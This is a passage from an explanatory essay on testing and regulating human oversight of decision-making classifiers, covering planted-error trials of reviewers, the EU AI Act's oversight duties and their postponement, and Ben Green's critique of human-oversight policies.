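The safest trial uses old cases with known outcomes, so it doesn't affect current patients or applicants. But reviewers may be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested, so a deployer may want to measure them during ordinary work. Whether this is ethical depends mostly on how the deployer plants errors.

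Replacing the classifier's right predictions with wrong ones on live cases is very hard to justify. If reviewers correct 40% of wrong predictions, 385 altered predictions would leave about 231 wrong decisions about real people. Reviewers would have made only some of those mistakes without the false predictions. At the least, someone else would have to check every decision made with an altered prediction before it took effect.

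Alternatively, the deployer can slip old cases into the queue, as Karla Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and show each one with the wrong prediction the classifier made on it. This avoids giving current patients false predictions, but the old cases take up reviewers' time and delay current ones. The deployer must also make sure that a planted case can't trigger a phone call, a treatment or an entry in somebody's record, and that it doesn't identify the original patient.

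A fair deployer would tell reviewers beforehand that some cases are tests, without saying which, and would bar managers from using the results to discipline anyone. The warning might make reviewers more alert, so the trial could overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planting too many errors would have the same effect, and could also teach reviewers to distrust a classifier that is usually right. Revealing each planted case soon after the decision reduces that risk and gives reviewers feedback they might otherwise never get.

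### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes interpretation and oversight legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. The article doesn't require a readable model or any particular explanation method.

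According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

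These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains all three articles now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. National Law Review lists education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses with the earlier date, and medical devices among the products with the later one. Fraud detection falls outside the credit-scoring category, so many fraud classifiers may not count as high-risk.

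A separate duty to help staff understand AI already applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply with the high-risk rules.

Those standards could matter a lot, because neither article specifies how many errors an overseer should catch. A provider might meet the duty on automation bias with a warning in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. The deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets, how long each may take and whether an override needs a supervisor's approval. Instead of accepting a warning, a standard could ask for evidence from trials like the one above, run in conditions close to those of actual use.

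### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies assume people have abilities they have not shown. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

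A deployer can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Giving reviewers discretion requires more of them, but the research Green reviews suggests that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In the documents that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are supposed to understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Green argues that freedom to disagree often makes decisions worse, that explanations and transparency haven't improved oversight, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

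Green also thinks the rules do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to its least powerful users. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But Green points out that if a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work instead of the software his department had chosen.

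Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and win public approval before starting. The three-group trial would supply much of that evidence. A small agency may have too few reviewers to run one, but several agencies that use the same system could run one together.

Green's argument is strong against rules that treat a person's presence as a safeguard, but weaker as a claim about what people can do. He says overseers face an almost impossible task because they must check a system that predicts better than they do. With good routing, though, a reviewer needs to beat the classifier only where it is weakest. Reviewers may also have facts that the classifier lacks, like the call workers in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as an exception.

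The rules are also worth keeping for reasons that don't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. A person refused a benefit can give a human decision-maker facts that the form had no room for, and somebody needs the authority to stop a system that has plainly broken down. Without a legal duty, an operator could remove reviewers to save money, leaving nobody to hear those facts or stop the system. Green wants governments to stop accepting human oversight as a remedy for an algorithm that they wouldn't trust on its own, but he doesn't want them to abandon oversight and leave decisions to algorithms.
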